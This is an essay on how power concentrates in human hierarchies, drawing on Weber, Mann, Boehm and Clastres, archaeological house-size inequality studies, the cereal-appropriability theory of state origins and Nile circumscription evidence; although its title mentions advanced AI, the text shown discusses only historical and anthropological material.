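# How Power Concentrates in Institutional Hierarchies: Historical Mechanisms and Their Bearing on Advanced AI

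## What institutional power is and how its concentration is measured

Power concentrates when a few people gain the ability to decide matters for many others. In an institutional hierarchy, that ability belongs to ranked positions, such as king, governor or general, and passes from one holder to the next. Sociologists, archaeologists, economists and political scientists study how such hierarchies arise and why some of them last. Every known community has had some way of making collective decisions, as the economist Leander Heldring (2025) points out in *Historical Government*, but many had no rulers, and some took care to stop anyone from becoming one. Only a handful of places produced a state without an existing state to copy or be conquered by, though few parts of the world lack one today.

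### A war leader and his heirs

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. The definition is deliberately wide, since almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose his will. Authority is a narrower concept that applies where a given group will probably obey a command and accepts to some degree that the person giving it has a right to do so.

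Suppose villagers threatened by raiders choose their best fighter to lead them. He has authority during the campaign, because they obey his orders, but when the raids stop they go back to ignoring him. Heldring cites the anthropologist Pierre Clastres on Native American groups whose war chief held substantial power on an expedition and lost all of it when peace returned. Weber called this kind of authority charismatic, because it rests on belief in one person's exceptional gifts. A leader who goes a long time without success is likely to lose it.

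Now suppose that the raids go on for thirty years. The fighter dies, and the villagers put his son in his place, although the son has never won a battle. They now obey a position. Weber would call this traditional authority, which belongs to whoever holds a position that custom has made sacred. His remaining type, legal authority, belongs to written or formal rules and to officials acting within them. The son's position has become an office, and the village now has an institution, a lasting set of rules and offices that outlives the people who fill it. If the son appoints lieutenants to command parts of the village in his name, there is also a hierarchy, an arrangement of offices in which people in higher offices give orders to people in lower ones. The son, his lieutenants and perhaps their families make up the elite, the minority that holds most of the power.

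If his descendants go on to rule a dozen villages, they may run a state, a lasting political organisation that makes and enforces binding rules over a population. Scholars disagree about where a state begins. In the same book, Weber reserved the word for a compulsory political organisation whose staff successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force, a definition he said he had framed to fit the modern state. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, kept most of Weber's elements (separate personnel, a centre, a bounded territory, binding rules) but dropped the part that nearly equates the state with armed force. Heldring uses a much broader definition that includes any stable political community that provides public goods.

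The choice of definition determines which societies are in the sample. The Alur of Uganda and Congo had a king who made rain and mediated quarrels, but he had no monopoly of force, no recognisable civil servants and no fixed territory. They had a state by Heldring's definition but clearly not by Weber's. Heldring's definition is too broad for studying domination because it includes communities in which nobody can compel anybody. Weber's is too strict for most of history and would exclude much of medieval Europe.

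### Three changes that people often run together

In the village story, power first passed to fewer people and later, in a separate change, became attached to an office. A third change would occur if the chief began using his power to keep it, for example by holding back part of the war tribute to feed armed followers who discourage rivals.

Any of these can occur without the others. Clastres's war chief held concentrated power, but not permanently. The Alur kingship was a lasting office with very little power, because the communities around the king recognised him only as far as he was useful to them. Modern elected leaders lead enormously capable organisations, yet voters can remove them, and as Mann observed, they do not brazenly kill or expropriate their enemies, which people would call a coup.

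Many bad inferences about the past come from treating evidence of one change as evidence of another. A warrior's rich grave suggests that his neighbours honoured him, but it doesn't show whether his children inherited anything or whether he could have forced the neighbours to dig it.

### The sources of power and the reach of rulers

In his multi-volume history *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann identifies four sources of power. Ideological power comes from the need for shared meaning, norms and ritual, and is usually based in churches. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume natural resources. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the centralised regulation of a territory. Mann had listed only the first three in his 1984 essay, where he argued that states use the same means of power as everyone else and differ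 only in being centralised over a bounded territory.

Most theorists treat military power as part of the state, and Mann's decision to separate them is contentious, as the sociologist Ralph Schroeder notes in his *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann. The sociologist G. William Domhoff gives Mann's reasons in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. The earliest states had little or no military capability. Most later ones did not control all the armed forces on their own territory, and armies that answered to no state carried out some conquests. Even an army that formally belongs to the state is usually separate from the other branches, which is why generals can overthrow governments. That last point seems enough to justify the separation for anyone studying how rulers fall.

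Holders of one kind of power can often turn it into another. For example, a chief can use his fighters to seize a grain store, and a priest can raise fighters from among his believers. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics, which changes from one form to another and has no primary form.

Mann also separates power over other people from power that people gain jointly by cooperating. Villagers who dig a canal together gain power over the river, perhaps without any of them gaining power over the others. A society can therefore become far more powerful with no change in how its members share that power.

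Mann's best-known distinction is between the despotic and infrastructural power of states. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's imaginary despot, the Red Queen, can shout "off with his head" and have it done at once if the person is at hand, but he is hard to catch once he is out of her sight. A modern democratic government cannot behead anyone on a whim, but it can tax incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and enforce its will almost anywhere in its territory within a day. A state can be high or low in each kind of power, which gives four types of state.

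| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Akkad, Egypt, Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

These are ideal types that real states only approximate, but Mann drew two historical patterns from them. Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster communications. Despotic power has risen and fallen in every period with no overall direction. Infrastructural techniques also spread beyond rulers. Writing in Mesopotamia began inside the state and supported the first empires. By around 1000 BCE, simpler alphabets were spreading among traders, village priests and loosely federated peoples such as the Phoenicians, whose strength came to rival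 that of the empires.

The two kinds of power are separate in principle but can affect each other. Mann thought that a state with great reach was more likely to act despotically towards individuals and weak minorities, even where dominant groups kept it in check. He also suspected that despotism made it harder for a state to mobilise its society, and argued that Britain did this more fully in the Second World War than either Germany or the Soviet Union.

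Power also differs by source. Formal rules grant de jure power, while de facto power comes from wealth, weapons or organisation, whatever the rules say. The king of medieval France had a well-defined realm on paper, but Heldring notes that his de facto power covered a narrow area around the capital, and beyond it he depended on cooperation. People can also hold more power than the rules grant. The Soviet party elite held despotic powers that were, in Mann's words, "sometimes strictly unconstitutional". A constitution is therefore weak evidence of who rules, but de jure power still matters because a formal title can last longer than the military force that first won it.

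### Measures, and what they miss

No instrument measures power directly. Researchers use stand-ins, and each catches a different part of it.

One of the oldest measures is a count of the levels of jurisdiction above the local community. A village that answers to a district chief, who answers to a king, has two levels above it. The anthropologist George Murdock coded this for hundreds of societies, and economists still use his figures. Heldring reports that Murdock counted two levels for the Kuba kingdom in Congo and three for nearby Rwanda. But the Kuba had courts with juries, a police force and taxation, while Rwanda had no police and no formal bureaucracy, and its kings governed through an army and networks of patrons and clients. The count ranks Rwanda higher but doesn't capture these differences or measure how much power each level holds.

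Seshat, a databank that codes the features of past societies so that researchers can test theories of history statistically, has a scale of centralisation. The release that Heldring used covers 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The scale has six steps:

- none, with no central authority;
- quasi-polity, a set of largely independent groups;
- nominal, where communities acknowledge a centre but run their own affairs;
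- loose, where the centre has some local control through cooperative elites;
- confederated state, where regions keep much autonomy but cooperate more closely;
- unitary state, where the centre appoints and removes regional leaders and receives the taxes.

Heldring merges these in pairs into low, middle and high. This makes small samples easier to handle but hides any move within a pair, such as a confederation turning into a unitary state. The more serious limit is that the scale describes how a centre relates to its regions, not how many people rule at the centre. A republic whose assembly appoints the governors and a tyranny whose despot appoints them could both score as unitary. The codes can also seem inconsistent with other evidence. Heldring counts writing, full-time officials and dedicated government buildings among the signs of organised government. Harappa, in the Indus valley,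 shows several of the signs on Heldring's list, yet Seshat classes it as a quasi-polity.

Archaeologists often measure houses when a society left no documents. The usual statistic is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all are equal, to 1, when one holder has everything. It is the average gap in size between all pairs of houses, divided by twice the average house size. If three houses measure 50 square metres and a fourth measures 250, the average size is 100. Three of the six possible pairs differ by 200 and the other three are the same size, so the average gap is 100 and the Gini is 100 / 200 = 0.5.

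Measured inequality in house size depends on where the archaeologist draws the boundary. If one village has ten houses of 50 square metres and the next has ten of 150, each village has a Gini of 0, but the two together have a Gini of about 0.26. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* (Crema, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) compares the Gini of the whole region with the average Gini of its individual sites for 58 regional groups of settlements. It also reshuffles the houses among the sites at random to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. In 42 of the 58 groups, the real gap was larger than chance would explain. The gap also tended to be wider where there were more levels of settlement, from hamlets up to cities, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match). House sizes across a region therefore seem to reflect political hierarchy, though only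 loosely.

Excavation can also bias estimates of inequality in either direction. A small random sample will probably miss the few enormous houses, which makes a society look more equal than it was. However, archaeologists tend to find and excavate large houses and large settlements, which can make it look less equal. Crema and colleagues think this second bias probably explains some of the patterns in their own data. It is also unclear whether a large house means the same thing in a crowded city as in a country town.

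A fourth measure is the size of the ruling coalition, the number of people whose support a ruler must keep in order to stay in office. It comes closest to what most people mean by concentrated power. Two kings may both appoint every governor, but one may need the consent of forty clan heads while the other needs only the support of the commander of his guard. Weber observed that a ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy when his interests are closely tied to those of his bodyguard and his subjects are helpless. The coalition is hard to count because lists of councillors or voters show who has a formal say, and the people whose desertion would bring the ruler down may not be on any list. Often nobody learns who they were until they desert. For societies without writing, the number is close to unknowable. A small coalition also does not make a ruler safe, since a king who depends on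 one commander gives that commander a great deal of power.

### Wealth is not the same as power

House sizes are the most plentiful evidence for early societies, but they may not show who ruled, because wealth can bring power without authority. A large bank, for example, may be able to force smaller banks into a cartel. Weber counted this as power in his broad sense, but as authority only if the bank's managers could issue orders that the others would obey simply because they were orders. He admitted that the line blurs in practice, and that there are many steps between being in debt and being a debt slave.

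Severe coercive power can also exist without affecting the size of anyone's house. Heldring relates that some peoples on the North American Plains appointed a police force for the communal hunt. The police could confiscate game, whip offenders, destroy their property and kill those who resisted, but the force disbanded when the hunt ended and the camp broke up. A rising Gini is a good reason to look for concentrated power, but establishing that it existed takes evidence of who could give orders, to whom, and what happened to people who refused.

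### Extraction or cooperation

The choice of measure also reflects an older disagreement about what states are for. Friedrich Engels argued that the state secures the possessing class's right to exploit everyone else, and the economist Mancur Olson described the state's founder as a "stationary bandit", who settles in one place and taxes regularly instead of looting once. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke instead saw government as a solution to problems that individuals cannot solve alone, such as keeping the peace, and the historian Karl Wittfogel applied the idea to irrigation. Heldring calls this the "fundamental dichotomy" of the field. Scholars who see states as extractive have tended to look for them where they find inequality, taxation and repression, so their theory partly shapes their evidence. Researchers have since tested the two accounts against each other by studying crops, rivers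 and barriers to migration. Both accounts can also apply to the same case. When the price of coltan, a bulky ore that is hard to hide, jumped in 2000, armed groups in eastern Congo took over mining villages, taxed the output and offered the villagers protection in return.

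## How small societies prevent domination and when they stop

A village chief can feed armed followers from the war tribute only if his neighbours tolerate it, and in many small societies they would not. This is odd from an evolutionary point of view, because the African great apes live in dominance hierarchies, as have most human societies over the past five thousand years. Yet nomadic hunter-gatherers usually have nobody who can give orders outside the family. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that these bands have a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which followers act together to dominate anyone who tries to rule them.

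### The weak against the strong

*Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999) starts from the view that some people will dominate others if they can and that nearly everyone resents being dominated. It does not assume that people are naturally equal or gentle. A group can stop a strong bully even when no member could do so alone. Its members watch for what Boehm called upstarts and respond more harshly the further an upstart goes.

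Small societies use their mildest measures before anyone has done anything wrong. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a hunter who has killed a large animal is expected to come home, sit down quietly and, if asked, say he saw nothing much. The people who go to fetch the meat complain loudly that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, so they insult his meat to "cool his heart and make him gentle". A rule about arrows serves the same purpose. Whoever owns the first arrow to hit the animal shares out the meat, even if he was not on the hunt, and because the !Kung often trade arrows, this honour falls more or less at random.

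If mockery fails, people can criticise the upstart openly, ignore his orders or stop dealing with him. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived as an adopted daughter in a band of fewer than three dozen Utku Inuit. When she broke their strong rule against open anger, they ostracised her for three months. A band can also drive someone out.

The last resort is killing, and Boehm's 1993 article collects cases from four continents. The !Kung sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. In parts of Arnhem Land, Aboriginal Australians got rid of men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, also in Australia, handed a quarrelsome man with strong magic to a vengeance party from another people. A Yaruro "chief" in South America was killed for making his own deals with outsiders, and the Netsilik Inuit executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them.

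These killings were practical because the victims had no bodyguards or police. A Hadza man in Tanzania could ambush a bully at little risk. Where clans feud, a man's relatives may avenge him if another clan kills him, but his own clan can kill him without starting a feud. The restraint on leaders therefore depends on their having no armed men who will protect them from everyone else.

Apes also form coalitions against dominant individuals, but these are small and short-lived. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (2008), which models how alliances form, supports the idea that larger brains enabled humans to form larger, longer-lasting coalitions by helping them follow other people's conflicts, remember past ones and recruit allies.

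Boehm's evidence is thinner than these cases may suggest. Several hundred studies of foragers contain only a few detailed accounts of a group confronting an upstart. Boehm replied that most control is quiet and happens early, and that anthropologists who stay for a year or two, usually to study something else, will miss rare events. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a band in which nobody tries to dominate anyone and a band that has just killed someone can both count as support.

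Other anthropologists had explained equality without supposing that anyone intended it. Nomads cannot carry much, so nobody gets rich, and families share big game because every hunter has bad weeks. Boehm answered that many small farming and herding communities are also egalitarian, and that none of these mechanisms covers all the cases. Practical needs and resistance to domination can both explain the same custom, since sharing meat evens out the !Kung diet and also keeps good hunters from dominating others. But if people are equal only because they are poor and mobile, their equality should end fairly quickly once they store food, whereas equality that comes from resisting domination should last until something weakens the resistance.

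Boehm's largest claim is that people lived this way for thousands of generations, until about twelve thousand years ago. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) challenges this with archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast, whose people did not farm. The case does not refute Boehm, because his claim is about nomadic bands and many Northwest Coast peoples spent the winter in permanent villages, living on stored salmon. But it shows that his claim depends heavily on the assumption that early humans were nearly all nomads. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, who thinks that prehistoric executions made the human species less aggressive, concedes in a passage quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (2020) that their rate is impossible to quantify. Boehm also acknowledged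 that the equality he described was often mainly among men.

### Chiefs who could not command

Some of these societies did have chiefs. In *Society Against the State* (1974), the anthropologist Pierre Clastres argued that chiefs across much of lowland South America had prestige and duties but no right to give orders. A chief settled quarrels by persuasion, gave away his possessions when asked, and made speeches that nobody had to listen to. Clastres thought the office itself was a safeguard, because it put the most ambitious man in the group under permanent obligation to everyone else. He also wrote that war chiefs lost their power in peacetime, and told the story of the Apache leader Geronimo. Apaches followed Geronimo to avenge the massacre of his family by Mexican soldiers, but when he wanted to keep fighting after they had taken revenge, most of them stayed home.

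People did not need to have seen a state to organise against one, because they had all met bullies. Some had also seen states and may have wanted to avoid them. In the Seshat data, Heldring finds that communities with states nearby are less likely to be states themselves, and suggests that many chose not to be. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that they did not know how to build a state. It is weaker evidence that they chose not to, because nearby states may also raid these communities, or the communities may live on land that is difficult to govern.

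### Rulers for a season

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow took this argument further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), with examples of societies that set up a hierarchy for part of the year and then dismantled it. The Plains hunting police disbanded after each hunt, and Graeber and Wengrow stressed that the job rotated, so the people who gave orders one year had to obey others the next. Their Inuit example came from the French sociologist Marcel Mauss. In summer, Inuit families scattered to hunt and fish, each under the strong authority of an older man. In winter, they gathered in large communal houses and shared food and other wealth, and the older men lost most of that authority.

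They inferred from such cases that people who change their political order twice a year know that no order is natural. They therefore wanted to ask how people got "stuck" in one arrangement, and thought it a mistake to ask how inequality began. They admired Boehm's account of foragers as shrewd political thinkers, but objected that he then portrayed them all as choosing the same system for most of human history.

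Gathering together brought coercion on the Plains and equality in the Arctic. This makes it difficult to argue that the seasons determined how people organised themselves, on the grounds that a large hunt needs discipline and scattered families do not. A more serious objection is that the best-known Plains hunts were on horseback, with animals descended from those that Europeans brought to the Americas. These hunts are therefore poor evidence of what people did in the Ice Age, though they still show what people are capable of.

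Graeber and Wengrow argue that people could freely choose how to organize their societies, and the hardest fact for them to explain is that those choices converged. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) points out that societies in every region that permits farming began as small foraging groups and ended as large urban ones, with most of the variety in between. Something must have made hierarchy harder to dismantle.

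### Numbers, settled life and inheritance

Group size may explain when small societies stop preventing domination. The archaeologist Gregory Johnson argued in *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (1982) that groups that make decisions together come under more strain as they grow, because everyone has to deal with everyone else. He called this scalar stress. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a band of 30 has 435 pairs and a village of 150 has 11,175. The village has five times as many people but almost 26 times as many relationships that can go wrong.

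Reverse dominance depends on these relationships because people have to notice the upstart, discuss what they have seen and trust each other to act. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017) puts typical foraging bands at 20 to 30 people and describes communal decisions as increasingly unwieldy once societies have hundreds or thousands of members.

But a crowded group can split up or decide in stages instead of accepting a ruler. Johnson called deciding in stages a sequential hierarchy. Suppose that 30 people form five families of six. Each family settles its own view, which involves 15 pairs of people, and then the five families settle the matter among themselves, which involves 10 pairs of families. The total is 5 × 15 + 10 = 85 pairs instead of 435, and nobody has gained the power to command. Scalar stress can explain why large groups need some structure,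 but not why the people at the top can coerce the rest.

Shin and colleagues used a combined measure of social complexity that captures 77% of the variation among societies in the Seshat databank. Both population and the number of administrative levels correlate closely with this measure. But Heldring, using the same databank, finds no correlation between a community's size and its political complexity. These findings are probably compatible, because Heldring's scale measures central control, and the top layer of a large society need not control the layers below it.

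Settled life also makes it harder to escape domination by leaving. A forager can get away from a bully by joining relatives in another band, but a farmer who leaves loses a house, a cleared field and perhaps next year's food. But staying in one place is not enough to produce inequality. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (2025) reports that longer-lasting settlements tend to be slightly more unequal, but that how long people have already lived in a place does not predict how unequal it is.

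Stored wealth matters most when children can inherit it. They can inherit a herd, but not a great hunter's skill or most of a trader's friendships. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, describe "big men" in New Guinea who handled more pigs and shell valuables than anyone else but won prestige by giving them away. They therefore kept little wealth to pass on, and their houses were not much larger than their neighbours'.

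### Five thousand years of similar houses

In a familiar account, farming produces a surplus, somebody eventually takes control of it, and hierarchy inevitably follows. In 2025 a group of archaeologists tested parts of this account with a shared database of house sizes, the GINI project. Most of the figures that follow are Gini coefficients of house area within single settlements. For example, a large village in which half the houses measure 60 square metres and half measure 140 has a Gini of about 0.2.

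Kerig and colleagues compared the 2,000 years before crops became common with the 2,000 years after, in nine regions. The typical Gini was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 in both periods. They made the same comparison for herding and for animals that pull ploughs or carts, and could not establish a change at the 90% level for any of the three. There was weak evidence that inequality rose after crops arrived and, more doubtfully, that it fell after the other two innovations. For some regions, such as the Andes, the sample is too small to support a conclusion. But in western Asia and Cyprus the estimated changes are close to zero, which is good evidence that farming had little effect on housing inequality there.

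The longest regional record comes from the Carpathian Basin, the plain around the middle Danube. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) assembles data from 110 sites dating from about 6000 to 1000 BCE, 68 of which had enough houses to calculate a Gini coefficient. The average was 0.209, with 0.210 in the earlier part of the sequence and 0.202 in the later part, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Graves look far more unequal than houses, but their average Gini also barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.75. The spread between communities did grow, as some Bronze Age communities came to tolerate much larger differences than others.

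Duffy and colleagues think that people kept inequality down in several ways. They buried valuables with the dead, which took wealth out of circulation. They put spare labour into shared works, such as the ditches at Polgár-Csőszhalom in Hungary, where villagers with little visible inequality dug out some 29,000 cubic metres of earth around 4800 BCE. They also moved away, as land was plentiful enough that little stopped them from starting again elsewhere. Settlements lasted about 400 years on average in the earlier period and about 210 in the later one. Bronze may have changed this. From around 1500 BCE, scales and broken-up pieces of metal suggest that people used bronze as money, which is easy to store and inherit.

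The later evidence is sparse. Only 11 of the 68 settlements with a Gini coefficient date from the Bronze Age, and recognisable houses are rare towards the end of that period, when people were building huge enclosures that some archaeologists attribute to an elite. But the Bronze Age houses that survive come from major sites such as fortified settlements, where inequality should be highest, so their low Gini coefficients are still informative.

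Growth does not predict inequality well either. In *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) found that larger settlements and more productive societies were somewhat more unequal on average, but that these factors left most of the variation unexplained. Inequality rose when the largest houses grew fastest, which is nearly true by definition, but whether they did was unrelated to how fast a region's houses grew overall. In Archaic Greece, for example, living standards improved while inequality fell.

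Taken together, the studies fit a view in which farming seems to have raised the maximum inequality a society could reach without determining how unequal it became. They rule out the stronger claim that farming brought inequality quickly and everywhere. *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025), which has the largest sample, with 47,019 houses at 1,176 sites, found that the most unequal settlements in each major region tend to come late. In southwest Asia, the sharpest rise followed the first cities, thousands of years after the first farms. Evidence from the Northwest Coast suggests that stored food could raise the maximum even without farming.

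Households with similar houses can also differ in wealth and power. Ortman and colleagues argue that house size in preindustrial societies reflects a household's income but understates its accumulated wealth, because people could turn a surplus into valuables or debts owed to them. In parts of New Guinea where people farmed less intensively, "great men" rose through war, hunting and ritual, but their dominance brought them no extra wealth.

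The form of government explains some of the variation in inequality that growth does not. Across all the sites that Feinman and colleagues examined, the number of political levels alone accounts for 16% of the variation in Ginis. At sites with at least 50 measured houses, it accounts for 27%, which rises to 42% when combined with a score for how autocratic the government was. Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were large cities with collective government and fairly low inequality. The score has a weakness, because experts based it partly on architecture, and a palace can make a city look both autocratic and unequal. But Chelazzi and Lawrence (2026), in *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia*, reached a similar result using a different approach. Among 1,852 buildings at 80 sites, inequality rose with settlement size only in politically complex societies,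 and mainly at their major centres.

The highest Gini coefficients in the larger sample come from autocratic centres in regions with herd animals and metals. Feinman and colleagues suggest that these forms of wealth, though they did not create autocrats, let rulers whom institutions already failed to check grow rich without depending much on other people's labour. Rulers who did depend on that labour had to keep their workers from leaving.

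## How rulers gain by controlling food and blocking escape

A ruler who lives off other people's work has to find what they produce, take a share of it and keep the producers from leaving. Some crops and landscapes make this much easier than others. Anthropologists and economists have used these differences to explain why states arose in the Nile valley and on the coast of Peru but not in the Amazon or New Guinea.

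### Grain and cassava

The idea that a farming surplus leads to hierarchy goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that the amount of food mattered less than its appropriability, or how easily someone can seize or tax it.

Cereals such as wheat, rice and maize ripen in a particular season, so farmers have to harvest them within a short period and live on the crop for the rest of the year. Grain keeps well and packs a lot of energy into little weight, so a tax collector who arrives after the harvest knows where the food is and can carry off enough to feed a distant court. Cassava is harder to tax because farmers can leave the root in the ground until they want to eat it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes them heavy to move. The political scientist James Scott observed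 that there is no historical record of a state based on cassava.

Farmers have used this difference to protect themselves. During the Dutch wars of the late sixteenth century, villagers along the Spanish army's route learned to leave their potatoes in the ground and dig them up only as needed, because soldiers looking for food preferred to raid barns. In modern Malawi, many women, especially single women, grow bitter, toxic cassava that takes a lot of work to make edible, because thieves prefer the non-bitter kind.

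Mayshar and colleagues also think that taxation can create a surplus where none existed. Suppose that each farmer needs one tonne of grain a year to survive, and that 100 farmers grow 100 tonnes. They have nothing to spare, but an armed elite takes a fifth of every harvest. Some farmers starve or have fewer children, and those who remain have more land each. If total output is 10 times the square root of the number of farmers, the population settles at 64. These farmers grow 80 tonnes, hand over 16 and keep 64, which is one tonne each. The surplus of 16 tonnes would not exist without the tax. If the elite also keeps bandits away, the population need not fall at all.

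This would explain why better hunting never produced kings. Hunters became more productive over thousands of years, but population growth absorbed the gains. It should have absorbed most of the gains from farming too, since farm output also rose slowly, over several millennia. But grain farmers had stores worth seizing, unlike hunters who lived from hand to mouth.

In the theory's formal model, farmers divide their land between cereals, which bandits and tax collectors can take, and tubers, which they cannot. A state survives only if its taxes cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away, and farmers grow enough taxable grain only where cereals yield much more than tubers. The model therefore predicts that a place where both crops grow abundantly may never have a state.

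### Testing the grain theory

Societies that grow grain tend to have more hierarchy, but rulers may have made them grow it. In ancient China, for example, officials forcibly irrigated rice fields at the same time to impose a single growing season, according to *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022). Mayshar and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, a factor that affects which crop people grow but that rulers cannot change. They used climate data to estimate how many calories a hectare of cereals could yield without irrigation, then subtracted the figure for the highest-yielding root or tuber.

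They first applied this to 1,248 societies in Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*, using his count of levels of jurisdiction to measure hierarchy. Societies that mainly grew cereals had 0.70 more levels than the others. Using the instrument, they estimate that growing cereals adds more than one level, roughly the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom or between a large chiefdom and a state. Land productivity made no difference once they accounted for cereals, and farming societies that lived on roots had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm. The evidence on taxation is thinner because it covers only 56 societies, and in one version of the test the link between cereals and taxes is no longer statistically significant when societies are compared only within continents.

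The *Atlas* mostly describes societies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and it over-represents isolated peoples with little hierarchy. To look further back, Mayshar and colleagues used the crop exchange that followed Columbus's voyages. Before 1500, the Americas had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes but only one major cereal, maize. The Old World had all the other major cereals, but its only major root crop was the yam. The exchange changed the advantage of cereals over root crops more in some places than in others.

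They followed 151 present-day countries from 1000 to 1950, using an index that is 0 for no authority above the tribe, 0.75 for a chiefdom, and 1 for a government above the tribal level. When the advantage of cereals rose by one standard deviation, the index rose by 0.19. More productive land again had no significant effect. Before 1500, the index was not already changing differently in the countries that would later gain most from the new cereals.

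The timing fits poorly, though. Much of the rise in hierarchy came in the sixteenth century, but Mayshar and colleagues note that farmers in Europe and Africa took up American crops only in the seventeenth. Meanwhile, Europeans were conquering much of the Americas. Leaving out the years in which countries were colonies or protectorates reduces the estimate by about a third. The effect remains, as it does when they drop the years from 1500 to 1750, but conquest may well account for part of it.

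For the ancient world, they mapped the wild relatives of crops, which show where people could have started farming each one. They divided the world's land into squares measuring one degree of latitude by one of longitude. In the Old World, a square with wild cereals but no wild roots or tubers had a 21% chance of containing a city founded before 400 CE, compared with 1.3% for all other squares. In most versions of the test, places with both kinds of plant had no more cities than places with neither, as expected if farmers who had a choice preferred roots and tubers, which were harder to take.

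A comparison of 825 archaeological sites from before farming arrived with 3,309 from after it gives a similar result. Traces of settlement became more common after farming arrived only where it probably began with cereals alone. The comparison controls for fixed differences between places, such as altitude, but settlements, even cities such as Mohenjo-daro, are weak evidence of rulers.

Mayshar and colleagues admit that none of their tests proves the theory. Some unmeasured feature of the land could still explain several of the results. They also cannot show that taxation is what connects grain to hierarchy, because communities may have needed leaders to build and manage shared granaries, or to keep order among grain traders. Their division of crops is also crude, since the Incas could store potatoes fairly easily by freeze-drying them. And some states, such as Venice, lived mainly by taxing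 trade.

Individual cases mostly fit the theory. When the sweet potato reached New Guinea in the seventeenth century, food production and population grew substantially and people held lavish pig feasts, but the highlands remained divided among warring groups. In the Congo basin, the Bushong people adopted maize and built a kingdom, while the Lele across the river avoided cereals and had no such hierarchy. But a Bushong leader promoted maize, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this case to argue that political change came first.

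The long delay between grain storage and states is a harder problem for the theory. People in the Jordan valley were storing grain in communal pits by about 9000 BCE, and the first states arose more than five thousand years later. Kerig and colleagues also found that housing inequality in western Asia barely changed after farming arrived. Stored grain may have been necessary for most early states, but it was not enough to produce them. During those millennia, farmers who disliked a would-be ruler could perhaps still move away.

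### Nowhere to go

In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed that states arose where people could not move away, a condition he called circumscription. He defined a state as a central government that rules many communities and can draft men, collect taxes and enforce laws (quoted in Heldring). Carneiro argued that farming villages fight over land. In the Amazon basin, defeated villagers could settle elsewhere and live about as well as before, so the victors gained no subjects. In Peru, mountains, desert and sea surrounded the good land, so the losers had to stay and submit.

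Mayshar and colleagues object that most Pacific islands developed only limited hierarchy, even though the ocean encloses them even more completely. They point out that Pacific islanders and Amazonians both lived on tubers, while the valleys of western Peru grew mostly maize. Carneiro's two main cases therefore differ in crop as well as landscape. Separating the explanations requires a place where the crop stayed the same while the chance of escape changed.

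Mayoral and Olsson (2024), in *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development*, define circumscription as the productivity of the land a state controls relative to that of the land around it. Suppose a farmer in ancient Egypt grows ten sacks of grain beside the Nile and could get the equivalent of six in the hinterland. The pharaoh can take up to four sacks before the farmer would do better by leaving. If wet years raise the hinterland's yield to eight, the pharaoh can take only two.

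Two separate weather systems make this testable. Monsoon rain in the Ethiopian highlands fed the Nile's summer floods, while winter rain from the Mediterranean watered the Sinai and the southern Levant, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Mayoral and Olsson reconstructed both from the chemistry of cave stalagmites and compared them with the political record from 2686 to 1140 BCE, extending it to about 760 BCE in some tests. They divided the longer period into five-year intervals. One king ruled throughout in 61.4% of these, the ruler changed in 20.6%, and 18% had no central rule.

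Unusually high or low floods went with more instability, as expected, because they ruined harvests and Egyptians held the pharaoh responsible for the river. When the hinterland was wetter, state capacity, measured by territory and pyramid building, declined, and instability rose after a delay. Rain in the Sinai should not have harmed crops beside the Nile, so it probably weakened the pharaoh by giving his subjects somewhere to go. The delay also makes sense if people left gradually.

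Rain could instead have strengthened Egypt's neighbours. Mayoral and Olsson reply that few foreign powers seriously threatened Egypt in this period, apart from the Hyksos, who ruled part of the country around 1600 BCE. Direct evidence of farmers leaving is also scarce, because mobile people leave few remains. The measure of instability doesn't distinguish kings who died naturally from kings overthrown by rivals.

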